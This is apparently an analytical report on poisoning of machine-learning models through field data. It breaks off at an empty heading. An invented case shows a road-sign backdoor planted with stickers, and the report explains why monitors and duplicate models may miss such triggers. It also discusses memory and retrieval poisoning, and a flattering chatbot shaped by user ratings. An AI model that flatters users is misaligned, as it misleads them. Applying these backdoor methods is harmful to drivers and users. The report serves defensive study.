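# Data poisoning through field data and online learning: the line between development and operation

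## How data from operation become training data

Data poisoning is the deliberate insertion or alteration of training samples so that the model trained on them behaves as an attacker wants. Attackers once needed some access to the developer's data, such as through a stolen login, a bribed employee or a public dataset that the developer was about to download. Many companies now also retrain their products on data collected during use. Car makers train driver assistance on clips from customers' cars, and software companies train coding assistants on the suggestions that users accept or reject. Anyone who can influence these data can influence the next version of the model without entering the maker's network. Such field-data poisoning begins while one release is in service and causes harm through a later one, so it is hard to say whether it is a development fault, an operational attack or both.

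### Training, release and operation

A machine-learning model contains a large set of numbers, its weights, that turn an input such as a photograph into an output such as "speed limit 30". To set the weights of a road-sign recogniser, developers usually collect example images, attach the right answer (the label) to each, and let an algorithm adjust the weights until the model's answers come close to the labels. The examples take the place of a written rule for what a road sign looks like, so whoever controls some of the examples controls some of the model's behaviour.

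Developers then test the model and release it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls the periods before and after release the training stage and the deployment stage. This report uses the terms development time, for the phase in which developers design, train and test a given release, and operation, for the phase in which that release is in service and receives inputs from the world. In most products the weights stay fixed during operation, so a car that misreads a certain sign today will misread it next week, however often it drives past.

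Field data, meaning anything a product records in service, can change the product's trained model only through a new release. Development and operation are phases of a particular release, so the development of one release overlaps in calendar time with the operation of the previous one. While customers drive with release 7, engineers are already training release 8 on the data release 7 records.

### The retraining loop

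Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025), all at the chip maker Qualcomm, describe this cycle in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, using the industry's name for it, the "data flywheel". A manufacturer flags errors in production, sends them back for new labels, retrains the model on the corrected data and deploys it again. They say Tesla's version has taken in data from more than 9 billion miles of supervised driving.

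The loop starts with cars recording selected moments. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) recommends saving only those with high safety value, such as emergency braking, sharp turns, close encounters and cases where perception results diverge. BMW does this with customers' cars in the European Union. If the owner has consented, the newest models save up to 120 seconds of exterior video when, for instance, the automatic emergency brake engages or the driver suddenly swerves, according to BMWBlog's *BMW Is Using Customer Cars To Make Safety Systems Better* (2026). IEEE Spectrum's *The Radical Scope of Tesla's Data Hoard* reported that a Tesla may also save a snapshot when its Autopilot system detects a specific object that the company's engineers want to learn about.

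Customers' cars are a fairly new source of training data for some makers. Until recently, Mercedes-Benz trained its driver assistance only on images from test vehicles, and it is now adding images from the cars of consenting owners. Volkswagen is extending a similar programme from Germany to about 40 European countries, as the Croatian newspaper Večernji list reported in *Vozači Volkswagenovih automobila, biste li dijelili ove podatke s drugima?* A maker chooses the driver and the route for its test vehicles, but not for customers' cars.

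Selection begins in the car. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* describes a scheme in which the car discards poor and redundant recordings, corrects the timing, checks the calibration of its sensors, removes some personal details and compresses what remains. It then uploads the clips in order of priority, as bandwidth allows. Such clips are small, and Tesla's *Data Provision Disclosure* lists its Fleet Learning videos, which owners must opt into, at several megabytes each. BMW deletes the vehicle identification number as soon as it receives the data. This protects the owner and also removes the link between a clip and the car that filmed it.

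The next step is labelling. Few makers could afford to have people mark every sign and lane in so much video, so large models do much of the labelling. Abbaspour and colleagues list traffic signs among the things such models label. They concede that the labels contain errors and that human review is slow because nobody can predict where the errors will be, so they propose a further automatic check. If a wrong label still gets through, the new model is trained on it as if it were correct.

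Training can start automatically when new data arrive, as on a platform the survey describes. The platform stores the resulting candidate model with a record of the data version and configuration used to train it. The candidate is then tested. Developers keep three separate sets of data: one for training, one for tuning settings and comparing versions during development, and one for grading the final model. In robotics, *Physical AI* (2026) includes a formal step in the loop that keeps a candidate only if it outperforms the current model when both act in the evaluation tasks.

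Such tests catch a model that has become worse in general. They are much less effective against a model that has improved everywhere except on one rare kind of sign, because the test set may contain no pictures of that sign, or may contain pictures with the same wrong label. Abbaspour and colleagues warn against splitting consecutive video frames between training and test data, or drawing both from the same streets, because this inflates the scores. Hostile clips in both sets would do more harm, because the test would count the planted error as a correct answer.

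A candidate that passes is released as an over-the-air (wireless) software update. The survey recommends that makers start with a limited fleet or region, monitor the safety figures, widen the release in phases and keep a one-click return to the previous version. Outsiders cannot easily judge how closely any company follows this scheme, and the survey's own comparison of makers is based on public statements. Once in service, the new release records the clips for the next one.

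### How long a sample waits, and who decides

A sample recorded in operation can take minutes or months to change the model in service. The common arrangements differ in this delay and in whether anyone decides on a release before the model changes.

In batch retraining, the arrangement described so far, the developer trains a new release from stored data, tests it and decides whether to ship it. Clips may stay in storage for weeks, which leaves time to inspect them.

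Periodic tuning on user ratings applies the same idea to chatbots and similar products. Users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, or show their opinion by what they do next, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of what they approved. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025) wrote in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that most providers of language models train on static datasets or paid labellers' work and release a new model only every few months. Their company, which makes the code editor Cursor, is an exception. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit, and rolling out a version and collecting the responses to it takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

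Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give a simplified version of the arithmetic, which shows how directly a user's keystroke can act on the weights. The user's response determines the score, with no labeller involved. The model gets 0.75 points if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if the model shows no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing the suggestion earns on average 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), which equals *p* − 0.25. Training favours higher scores, so the model learns to show suggestions whose estimated chance of acceptance is above 25%.

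Cursor trains Composer, its larger coding model, in a way that falls between batch retraining and online learning. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a cycle of about five hours. In each cycle, the company turns users' responses into rewards, updates all the weights, runs the new version through its evaluation suites and deploys it if the results are good. Cursor therefore makes a release decision several times a day. Jackson and colleagues do not state whether a person or a script makes it, but each cycle uses billions of tokens of user interaction, more than anyone could read in five hours.

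Federated learning trains a model on users' devices. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, guidance from a non-profit foundation for software security, describes a round in which the server sends the current model to the devices, each device trains its copy on local data and returns the updated model, and the server merges the updated models into one. New data can affect the model in use after one round, plus any testing the operator does before sending out the merged model. The raw samples can stay on the device throughout, which helps privacy but prevents the operator from inspecting them. According to OWASP, the large number of devices, some of them possibly malicious, creates more opportunities for poisoning.

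In online learning, the model changes during operation as data arrive, and no one decides separately whether to release each update. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned this way from Twitter users in 2016, and the company withdrew it within a day.

| Arrangement | How long a sample waits | Release decision in between |
|---|---|---|
| Batch retraining | Weeks to months | Yes, for every release |
| Periodic tuning on user ratings | Usually months; about five hours for Cursor's Composer | Yes, though it may rest on automatic tests alone |
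| Federated learning | One training round, plus any testing | Possible for the merged model; the operator may never see the samples |
| Online learning | From moments to hours | None for the single update |

### Poisoning, backdoor and trigger

Some attackers poison data to make a model worse overall, which ordinary accuracy tests tend to expose. Others want to cause one particular error and leave everything else intact. The best-studied form of this second kind of poisoning is the backdoor, a learned behaviour that stays hidden until a particular pattern, called the trigger, appears in the input.

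Vassilev and colleagues trace the backdoor to BadNets, an attack that Gu and colleagues published in 2017. Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some of the training images and changed their labels to a class of their choice. The model learned to associate the patch with that class, so it put any image with the patch there and classified other images normally. A backdoor attacker therefore has to act twice, first to get a pattern into the training data and later to show it to the finished model.

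BadNets assumes that the attacker assigns the labels. Someone who submits samples through a product usually cannot, because the maker labels them later. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack under this restriction "clean-label". They consider the restriction more realistic, and note that such attacks typically need more poisoned samples. An attacker in the field can also alter the scene so that the maker's labelling process produces the wrong label.

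### An invented example

The following case is invented, and later sections return to it. A car maker sells a driver-assistance system that reads speed-limit signs and sets the car's speed accordingly. Every quarter the company retrains the system's sign recogniser on clips from 200,000 customers' cars. The cars save a clip whenever the recogniser reads a sign with low confidence.

In March an attacker puts small yellow stickers on several 30 speed limit signs. The current release of the sign recogniser still reads these signs correctly, but with low confidence. In April passing cars film the signs and upload the clips. The maker's labelling program misreads a 30 with a yellow sticker as an 80, and the sample of labels that employees check happens not to include these clips. In May the maker trains the next release on the mislabelled clips. The new release does better than the old one in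 the tests, and in July the maker sends it over the air to the whole fleet. In October someone puts the same sticker on a 30 sign before a sharp bend. A car reads the sign as 80, speeds up and crashes.

The crash happened seven months after the first sticker, and the release that carries the backdoor came three months after the upload of the clips. The yellow sticker is the backdoor's trigger. The attacker never touched the maker's computers. Unless someone finds the clips and removes them, the next quarterly run may train on them again.

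### Two attacks that leave the weights alone

An attacker can also fool a finished model directly with an input crafted to make it err, which researchers call evasion. Vassilev and colleagues mention altered images of stop signs that vision systems mistook for speed-limit signs. On the road, evasion and poisoning may look identical and even use the same sticker, but their effects differ once someone cleans the sign. After an evasion attack, the car reads the clean sign correctly and the problem is over, at least at that spot. In the invented case, a road crew could remove every sticker in May, and the July release would still carry a backdoor that a new sticker anywhere in the fleet's territory could trigger. Evasion can also be a step towards poisoning, as it is here, where the sticker fools the labelling program, itself a finished model, and the recogniser learns the mistake from the resulting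 labels.

The other related attack is to plant text in a chatbot's stored memory. Some chatbots keep notes from earlier conversations, and many business systems look up documents before they answer (retrieval-augmented generation). In both cases the software places the stored text in the model's input, so a hostile note can distort answers for weeks without changing the model's weights. OWASP argues that such a document store controls the model's behaviour much as training data do and deserves the same protection. This is sound advice on protection, but the repair differs. Deleting the planted note removes the cause, whereas an operator who deletes a poisoned clip still has a model that learned from it. If the provider later trains a release on answers shaped by the planted note, the attack becomes a case of field-data poisoning.

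## Development fault, operational attack, or both

In the invented case, an investigator could trace the October crash to the first stickers in March, the mislabelling in April, the training run in May or the new sticker in October. The first and last of these events happened on the road, and the other two inside the maker's systems. Anyone who blames a "development fault" or an "operational attack" is choosing which events to treat as the cause, and therefore who should have prevented the crash.

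### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers who study dependability, a system's ability to deliver service that people can justifiably trust, have a vocabulary for sorting such causes. Much of it comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), by Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues. The paper defines a failure as an event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An error is the part of a system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error.

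A fault can lie dormant until some input, called the activation pattern, makes it active. In the July release, the fault is a link between a yellow sticker and the number 80, learned in training and stored in the weights. It lies dormant all summer, until the October sticker, the backdoor's trigger, activates it. The car's software then holds the value 80, which is an error, and the failure occurs when the car speeds up. If the car had compared the reading with a map and kept to 30, the error would not have led to a failure.

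The chain repeats from one component to the next. When the sign recogniser reports 80, it has failed, and its wrong answer is an external fault for the speed controller. One can also follow the chain backwards, from the weights to the labels to the street. Since a fault is a cause that someone has singled out, what counts as the fault depends on which system one is asking about.

Avizienis and colleagues classify faults from eight viewpoints. These would give 256 combinations, of which they consider 31 likely. For field-data poisoning the important viewpoints are these:

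- The phase of creation is either development or use. Development runs from the first concept to the decision that the system has passed its acceptance tests.
- The system boundary separates internal faults from external ones, which come from the system's surroundings.
- The objective is malicious if someone meant to cause harm, and otherwise nonmalicious.

The taxonomy also has a viewpoint called intent, which is narrower than the everyday meaning of the word. It applies only to people who mean no harm, and separates mistakes, which they make without realizing it, from bad decisions, which they make deliberately. An attacker's purpose belongs under a different viewpoint, objective.

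An example of a hack from Avizienis and colleagues shows how the viewpoints combine. A program that exploits a weakness is an operational, external, malicious fault. The weakness itself, typically a programmer's mistake, is a developmental, internal, nonmalicious fault. They call such a weakness a vulnerability, meaning an internal fault that allows an external fault to do harm. Most such incidents therefore involve both a development fault and an operational attack, and this causes no confusion because the flaw exists before the attacker finds it. Field-data poisoning reverses the order, since the attacker acts in March and the flaw appears in the product in May. Avizienis and colleagues do not discuss machine learning, and their terms allow three readings of such a case.

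### The case for a development fault

Those who call field-data poisoning a development fault point out that the flaw is in the weights. A release misreads a stickered sign because of its weights, which in batch retraining no longer change after release. The July release has the backdoor and the previous release does not, so the backdoor arose in the May training run. That run came before the maker accepted the July release, and a fault that arises before acceptance is a development fault.

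The attacker's malice does not change this classification, because the 2004 taxonomy counts Trojan horses and logic bombs as development faults when someone plants them during development. (A logic bomb is code that does nothing until a certain event occurs, much like a backdoor in a model.) The classification also holds even though the product was already on sale, because Avizienis and colleagues use "maintenance" for every modification during a system's use and state that maintenance is a development process.

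An older scheme supports the same practical conclusion. In *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples*, Landwehr, Bull and colleagues (1994) documented 50 real flaws and sorted them partly by when each one entered the software. In one case, an operating system from the computer maker DEC had passed a security evaluation under US Department of Defense criteria, and a later release accidentally introduced a new flaw. Landwehr and colleagues conclude that software modified in maintenance needs the same review as new software. At least one safety analysis for machine learning also places poisoning in development. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) examines what could go wrong at each step of a model's development and lists data poisoning as a threat at the data collection step.

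This reading leaves out the attacker. Avizienis and colleagues list what surrounds a system during development: the physical world, the developers, some of whom may be malicious, their tools, and the production and test facilities. They include customers and intruders only in the surroundings of a system in use. The person with the yellow stickers has never worked for the car maker or touched its tools. A team that looks for malicious development faults only among the developers and tools on this list will vet its employees and secure its software, but will still train on the clips.

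A stickered sign fits the list's entry for the physical world only loosely, since the taxonomy describes that entry as the physical world "with its natural phenomena". The backdoor's classification holds either way, because it depends on when the flaw arose, regardless of who caused it. But the classification leaves open how the flaw got there, which a maker has to know to stop the next one.

### The case for an operational attack

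Others focus on the hostile act and classify the event as an attack on a product in operation, with the backdoor as only the resulting damage. In the 2004 taxonomy, a malicious external fault is an attack, and faults that come from a system's surroundings during use are operational. The attacker put up the stickers to cause harm while the cars were in service, and the cars filmed them as they normally would.

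Spam filters, a much older kind of product, show the appeal of this view. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, 2022) describes a company that floods people's mailboxes with spam containing a rival's name. Their spam filters learn to associate the name with spam and then block the rival's genuine advertisements. A mail user would find it odd to say that the filter had a development fault, because it worked until somebody attacked it.

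In the car maker's case, however, the cars on the road in March read the stickered signs correctly, kept to 30 and uploaded some video. Their weights did not change, and no driver received incorrect service. If the stickers were an attack on the release then in service, the attack failed. The harm fell on a later release that did not yet exist, so the cars in service were the route of the attack but not its target.

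A defender of this view can answer that the target was the driver-assistance system through all its versions, which is how customers understand the product. The attack then counts as a success again, but an operational fault is no longer tied to a particular system in use. An engineer who wants to know which releases are safe to drive has to treat each release as a separate system.

The taxonomy also describes intruders as people who try to exceed whatever authority they have, which is hard to apply to some data poisoning. Putting stickers on road signs is presumably illegal, but a chatbot user who presses thumbs-down on good answers is using a button the company provides to everyone. One can argue that permission to rate answers does not include permission to reshape the model. However, the company's access controls cannot separate hostile clicks from honest ones, because both are the same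 action.

### The training pipeline as a system in operation

On the third reading, both descriptions are correct, but they apply to different systems. This depends on treating the training pipeline, which runs the retraining loop, as a system in its own right.

1. The pipeline delivers a service. It takes in field data and produces candidate releases for the engineers who decide what to ship.
2. The pipeline is in operation. The maker put it into use some time ago, and it works every day, including the days on which the next release of the sign recogniser is still in development.
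3. A hostile clip that leads the pipeline to produce a bad candidate is therefore a malicious external fault in an operating system, which is to say an operational attack.
4. The bad candidate is a failure of the pipeline. The same defect, seen from the next release, is a development fault.

The last step relies on failures passing from one system to another. Avizienis and colleagues say that a failure can propagate between interacting components and through "the creation or modification of a system". They also note that faulty tools introduce some development faults, and that the tools used to build dependable systems must be dependable and secure.

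Landwehr and colleagues recount a well-known precedent from computer security, a method that Ken Thompson published in 1984 for sabotaging a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run. The sabotaged compiler inserts a secret way past the password check into future versions of the Unix operating system, and it inserts the same sabotage into future versions of the compiler. The attacker tampers with a compiler that is already in daily use, but the attack affects versions of Unix that nobody has built yet. Landwehr and colleagues classify the resulting flaw under development, at the stage when source code is compiled.

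Even the self-copying may have a counterpart in retraining. Suppose the car maker's labelling program also learns from the clips it has labelled. Once it has learned that a sticker means 80, it will mislabel new clips of stickered signs the same way, and the mistake will pass from each training set to the next.

This argument may apply too broadly, because every compiler, text editor and test bench is in operation while someone develops software with it. If that is enough, almost any development fault with an outside cause is also an operational event in some tool, and "both" is a correct but unhelpful answer. That is a fair objection to the word "both", but retraining pipelines differ from most tools in who can reach them. A car company's compiler normally gets its input from the company's programmers, whereas the company built its retraining pipeline to take much of its input from public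 roads and people outside the company. The pipeline's surroundings include the customers and intruders whom the taxonomy leaves out of the development environment, which was the gap in the first reading. The pipeline is also a target that the March attack did harm.

Under the taxonomy, the pipeline failed even though it trained on the clips exactly as its designers intended. A service can follow its written specification and still be unacceptable to its users, in which case the fault is in the specification. "Train on all uploaded clips whose labels pass a spot check" was an incomplete description of what the engineers wanted. The thin spot check was a vulnerability, which the maker may have accepted on purpose because checking every label would have cost too much. Avizienis and colleagues allow for such deliberate faults, committed for economic reasons and without malice.

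### Hard cases

Suppose an attacker's clip reaches the maker's servers, but a filter rejects it, or it stays in storage and no training run ever uses it. No release contains a flaw, so someone looking only for development faults has nothing to record, while someone looking for attacks will want to know who sent the clip and what else they sent. If the system in question is the pipeline, a stored clip with a false label is already an error, because it is part of the pipeline's state and may lead to a failure. It remains an error until someone deletes it or a training run uses it. Deleting it without a record would repair the pipeline but destroy evidence of the attempted attack.

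Suppose the backdoor gets into the July release, but the attacker loses interest and no sticker appears in October. The cars read every sign correctly until the maker retires the release. On the attack view, it is hard to say what the maker has suffered, since its fleet shows no incident. The development view handles this case well because it counts a dormant fault as a fault. On the pipeline view, the failure occurred when the pipeline delivered the candidate, months before anyone could have been hurt, so the maker has a reason to investigate even though no car has misbehaved. Such a fault is hard to find, but once an engineer suspects yellow stickers, a few test images will confirm it by making the model err repeatedly. Avizienis and colleagues call a fault solid if engineers can reliably reproduce it, as they can here, and elusive if they cannot.

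An online learner has no releases, so nobody can say that its flaw arose before acceptance. The 2004 taxonomy can still count every update as maintenance, and therefore as development, but the fit is imperfect because maintenance there involves an outside agent, such as a technician, and an online learner updates itself. Landwehr co-wrote both this taxonomy and the 1994 scheme, but the earlier scheme places the same update in operation. It reserves the word maintenance for changes made under configuration control, a procedure that tracks and approves them, and assigns other changes to running software, including those made by viruses, to operation.

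The attack view fits an online learner better than it fits the quarterly sign recogniser, because the system under attack is the one that goes wrong. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) takes a similar view, counting it as a form of unavailability when continual learning makes an application lose its original quality during operation. The pipeline view also still applies if "update" replaces "release". The part of the software that adjusts the weights receives the hostile input, and the part that answers users runs on the changed weights moments later. A designer can still use this distinction to decide where to put a check, but the data no longer sits in storage for weeks, when a person could carry the check out.

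An attacker can also act before the first release. While the car maker has sold nothing and is still filming with its own test vehicles, someone could put stickers on signs along their usual route. The first release may then have the same backdoor as the July release in the original case. This is not field-data poisoning, because no deployed product collected the samples, and it is not an attack on a product in service, because there is none. Yet the attacker used the same stickers and had the same effect on the weights. The pipeline view explains the similarity, because the system for collecting and labelling data was already running. Of all the hard cases, this one is the strongest objection to the idea that the attack is aimed at the product on the road.

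The last case has no attacker. Suppose 70 of 100 users approve when a chatbot flatters their business plan, while 50 approve when it points out a flaw. If the developer scores each approval as 1 and each disapproval as 0, flattery averages 0.7 and criticism 0.5, so training will favour flattery. OpenAI partly blamed such ratings when it withdrew an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025.

Nobody attacked the chatbot, so the attack view doesn't cover this case. Lists of failure types also tend to separate such cases from poisoning. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), for instance, lists training-data poisoning among the intentional failures that adversaries cause, and discusses unintentional failures separately. The users gave honest opinions, and it would be strange to call their clicks faults. The developer's decision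 to treat approval as the measure of a good answer is a better candidate for the fault. In the 2004 taxonomy this is a deliberate, nonmalicious development fault, a type that people often recognise only after the system has behaved unacceptably.

Sincere and hostile ratings can look the same to the company for a while, because both arrive through the normal rating button and both make the model drift. A team that searches for fake accounts will find none if the users were sincere, and may then wrongly conclude that the data are sound. The pipeline therefore needs a description of correct service that does not mention attackers, such as "the new version must not agree with false statements more often than the old one".

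The pipeline view handles all five cases because it separates the development fault from the operational attack and assigns each to the system it belongs to. Each of the other two readings fails on at least one case. The pipeline view is the most useful of the three for a maker whose product learns from field data.

### Who looks, when and how

Each reading sends different people to look for trouble.

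| If the maker treats poisoning as | Who looks | When | By what means |
|---|---|---|---|
| A development fault | The team building the next release | From data preparation to the release decision | Review of data and labels, tests of the candidate model |
| An operational attack | Security staff and those who monitor the fleet | While the product is in service | Logs, incident reports, monitors that run beside the model |
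| An attack on the pipeline that leads to a development fault | Someone with responsibility for the pipeline, working with both groups | Whenever data arrive, and again after any suspicious event in service | Checks on incoming data, and records that connect samples with releases |

Avizienis and colleagues describe fault removal during development as a cycle. Engineers verify that the system meets its conditions, diagnose whatever prevents it, correct that, and verify again in case the correction did harm. The cycle depends on engineers verifying the right conditions. The car maker tested whether the new recogniser read signs better than the old one, which it did.

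More testing of the same kind may not help much. Landwehr and colleagues argue that extra reviews and tests catch accidental flaws reasonably well but are much less likely to catch malicious ones, because their makers have hidden them. They suggest hiring more trustworthy programmers, looking for viruses and doing more penetration testing, in which friendly experts try to break in. Hiring trustworthy programmers does nothing against an outsider who tampers with signs in the street. Penetration testing is better suited to this case. The car maker could pay a team to put stickers on signs at a test track and see whether the resulting clips reach a training set.

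Once a release is in service, the maker can also run a monitor beside the model to reject inputs on which the model is likely to err. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) relate such monitors to the fault classes of the 2004 taxonomy. They treat an input from outside the system's design conditions as an interaction fault, which a monitor can typically recognise. They consider inputs that trigger a development fault far harder to detect, especially when those inputs lie within the design conditions and resemble the training data.

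A backdoor trigger can meet both descriptions. A 30 sign with a yellow sticker on a dry road in daylight is well within the conditions for which the maker designed the car. One common type of monitor raises an alarm when an image differs strongly from the training data. In March it might have raised one, because stickered signs were new. By July the training data included the clips of stickered signs that had trained the recogniser to give the wrong answer, and a monitor fitted to those data would probably accept such signs as normal. Dario and colleagues do not test a poisoned model, so this is an inference from how such monitors work.

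Adding a second recogniser, and having the car trust a reading only when the two agree, has a similar problem. Avizienis and colleagues point out that duplicate channels do not protect against solid development faults, because both copies contain the same fault, so the channels need separate designs. For trained models, separate designs would have to include separate data, because two different neural networks that learned from the same mislabelled clips may well agree on 80.

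If a backdoor is found in service, the maker usually repairs it in two stages. It first isolates the fault, for example by having the cars ignore any sign reading that contradicts the map, and removes it later. Removal requires going back to the pipeline to find the poisoned clips, take them out and train again. Warnings from elsewhere also lead back to the pipeline. Avizienis and colleagues include in preventive maintenance the search for development faults that have already caused errors in similar systems. If another manufacturer reports trouble with yellow stickers, the staff who monitor the fleet may be the first to hear of it, but the training team controls the store of clips. Unless someone is responsible for the whole pipeline, the warning may never reach the people who could act on it.

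The choice of reading also affects how a maker estimates the risk. Safety engineers disagree on whether malicious faults count as "systematic", their word for faults with a definite cause built into the design or the procedures. Braband (2017), in *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation*, considers both attacks and the flaws they exploit systematic in nature, whereas Analog Devices' *Are All Random Failures Systematic?* puts deliberate failures in a category separate from random and systematic ones. Under either classification, past failure rates are a poor guide to the risk. Thomas (2015), in *Fault, Failure and Reliability Again (short)*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, asked what becomes of a safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough, if the probability of catastrophe depends mostly on how much someone wants to cause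 it. Braband notes that the assessment can change as soon as a new vulnerability becomes known. The car maker could therefore infer little about the sixth year from five years without a poisoned clip, particularly if someone had just published a method that works.

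## Where attack taxonomies place models that keep learning

Risk analysts tend to start from a published catalogue of attacks on machine learning rather than a general theory of faults. They go through it entry by entry and decide whether each attack applies to their product, how likely it is and which team should handle it. Who reads an entry can therefore depend on the heading it appears under. Three such catalogues are the taxonomy that Vassilev and colleagues wrote for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, *ATLAS* (2020) from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, and the guidance from OWASP. All three cover data poisoning and mention models that learn from use, but they put the attack with the yellow stickers under different headings.

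### Sorting by stage

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the attack, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They define poisoning broadly as an attack during training, when the attacker might control some of the data, the labels, the model's parameters or the code. They place evasion in the deployment stage.

Classifying attacks by lifecycle stage works well for a model that developers train once. When they retrain a product, a day in March belongs both to the deployment of the current release and to data collection for the July release. An analyst who looks at the cars in service will see stickers that fail to fool a finished model, which is an unsuccessful evasion attack. Only an analyst who is already considering the July release will call the stickers poisoning.

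The list of capabilities describes the attack more exactly. An attacker with training data control can insert or modify some of the training samples, and one with testing data control can alter what the finished model receives. The March stickers give the attacker training data control, and the October sticker gives testing data control. Vassilev and colleagues remark that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require both. Getting both is hard if the training set is on a guarded server and the product runs somewhere else, but on a public road the attacker can do it with one sheet of stickers.

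The labels are harder to classify. The taxonomy has one entry for attackers who choose the labels and another for clean-label attackers, but the attacker in the invented case chooses no label and still causes a wrong one through an evasion attack on the labelling program. The sticker is therefore both a deployment-stage attack on the labelling program and a training-stage attack on the sign recogniser. If the maker analyses the two models separately, its staff may record a small evasion risk that leads to a few wrong labels for the labelling program, and no poisoning risk for the recogniser.

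### How hard is poisoning?

Vassilev and colleagues write that poisoning attacks are "difficult to mount in the real world" because they require control over the training process. They then list three real cases, involving Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Google's Gmail spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. They note that in all three, the attackers crafted their samples after the first release and relied on continuous updating. The attackers sent messages, emails and files, which any user could do.

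The reason given for the difficulty therefore does not fit the examples. Control over the training process would normally mean access to the machines, the code or the stored data. Under the taxonomy's own definition of training data control, an attacker needs much less, only the ability to insert some samples. Vassilev and colleagues also call black-box attacks the most practical, because the attacker needs no knowledge of the system and works only through its normal user interfaces. Poisoning through a rating button nearly fits that description.

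The claim that poisoning is difficult is still defensible. An attacker must get samples into the training set, and those samples must outweigh the honest data and teach the model the intended error. The attackers on Gmail, for example, sent millions of emails. None of the three cases, as Vassilev and colleagues describe them, involved a hidden trigger, so they show that outsiders can distort a learning system but not that outsiders can plant a backdoor in one. Three cases are also weak evidence of how often poisoning happens, particularly because a backdoor that nobody has triggered would not appear on such a list.

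An analyst who rates poisoning as unlikely needs to know which of these difficulties the rating is based on. If it assumes that the attacker would have to break into the training environment, it is wrong for any product that trains on uploads from the public. If it assumes that the attacker would need thousands of samples, it may be right, but the analyst should estimate the number for the product in question. The car maker, for example, saves clips only of signs that its recogniser reads with low confidence. Few of those clips may show signs reading 30, in which case a handful of stickered signs on a busy road could supply a large share of them.

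Another passage in the taxonomy suggests a reading of "training stage" that fits the real cases. Industrial plants use trained detectors to spot attacks on their control systems, and operators often retrain the detectors on operational data because a plant's normal signals drift. An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors while the operator is collecting this data, so that the detector learns to accept them and misses a real attack later. Vassilev and colleagues place the imitation at training time and the missed attack at deployment time, although the plant is running both times. "Training time" can therefore only mean that the detector learns from the false signals, whatever the plant is doing when the attacker sends them.

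The three real cases, Tay, Gmail and VirusTotal, are presented as a warning about online learning. Tay did change in real time, but the Gmail and VirusTotal models are described only as under continuous update from new samples, with no mention of whether anyone tested an update before it went into service. If Google or VirusTotal tested updates first, the case was closer to fast batch retraining, and the car maker should not assume that its quarterly test puts it in a safer category.

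### Sorting by the attacker's goal

MITRE organises its catalogue by the attacker's goal. The July 2026 version has 16 goals, called tactics, which run from reconnaissance to impact. Each tactic has techniques for achieving it. Case studies describe an incident or a research demonstration as a sequence of steps, each with a tactic and a technique.

"Training Data Poisoning", which OWASP still lists under the name "Poison Training Data", appears under one tactic, persistence. An attacker who seeks persistence wants to keep a foothold in a system through restarts, changed passwords and other interruptions. MITRE notes that a poisoned model may keep its new behaviour after the poisoned data are no longer accessible. This fits the road-sign case in one respect, because the backdoor remains after the stickers are gone.

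In another respect, persistence is a poor fit, because it means keeping a foothold, and the person with the stickers never entered the maker's systems. The catalogue's matrix shows the tactics in a fixed order, with initial access third and persistence sixth. An analyst who follows that order reaches poisoning after the break-in, and may conclude that a well-defended network is enough to prevent it.

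MITRE's description of the technique, revised in July 2026, can be read broadly or narrowly. It includes attackers who "manipulate feedback and data-collection processes", which covers false ratings as well as stickers. But it ends with only two routes: attackers may poison data after gaining access to a training pipeline, or poisoned datasets may arrive through a compromised supply chain. Someone who alters a road sign uses neither route, unless the analyst counts the public road as a supplier.

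The breakdown of the Tay case does something similar with Twitter users:

| Step | Tactic | What happened, according to MITRE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI model access | The attackers could reach Tay through Twitter messages |
| 2 | Initial access | Tay used its conversations as training data, and the attackers exploited this feedback loop |
| 3 | Persistence | Repeated offensive messages skewed Tay's dataset |
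| 4 | Impact | Tay began to repeat offensive language to innocent users |

MITRE lists the second step under a branch of supply chain compromise, which makes sense if a supplier is anyone whose data the company trains on. But a car maker's supply-chain review normally covers firms it has contracts with, so it would leave out people who walk past road signs. The step is still the most useful part of the breakdown because it identifies the feedback loop as the attacker's way in. For the car maker, the equivalent would be its cars uploading clips of any sign their software has trouble reading.

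The rest of the road-sign chain can also be put together from existing techniques. The March stickers fall under "Physical Environment Access", which covers an attacker who influences a model through the place where its data come from, and training data poisoning is the next step. In October the attacker again has access to the physical environment and uses "Insert Backdoor Trigger", and the misread sign is the impact. A case study on phone apps has almost the same October steps. Researchers built a backdoor into the apps' models and triggered it with an object in front of the camera. However, they added the backdoor by rewriting the model files, so the case involves no learning from field data.

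MITRE also rates the maturity of each technique. It rates training data poisoning "Realized" but inserting a backdoor trigger only "Demonstrated". This agrees with the three real cases in the NIST taxonomy, none of which seems to have involved a trigger.

A case study lists its steps in order but without dates, so the Tay attack, whose four steps took less than a day, would look much like the road-sign chain, which takes seven months. The car maker had weeks between upload and training to inspect the clips, a chance Microsoft did not have with Tay.

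In another MITRE case study, researchers bought expired web addresses that a large public dataset still pointed to, so they could have replaced the content with poisoned samples. MITRE records damage to the dataset and damage to models trained on it as separate impacts. The car maker could likewise log a stickered clip in storage as a harm, even if the clip never reaches a training run. MITRE's breakdown of the Tay case has no separate entry for damage to the dataset.

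### Sorting by what needs protection

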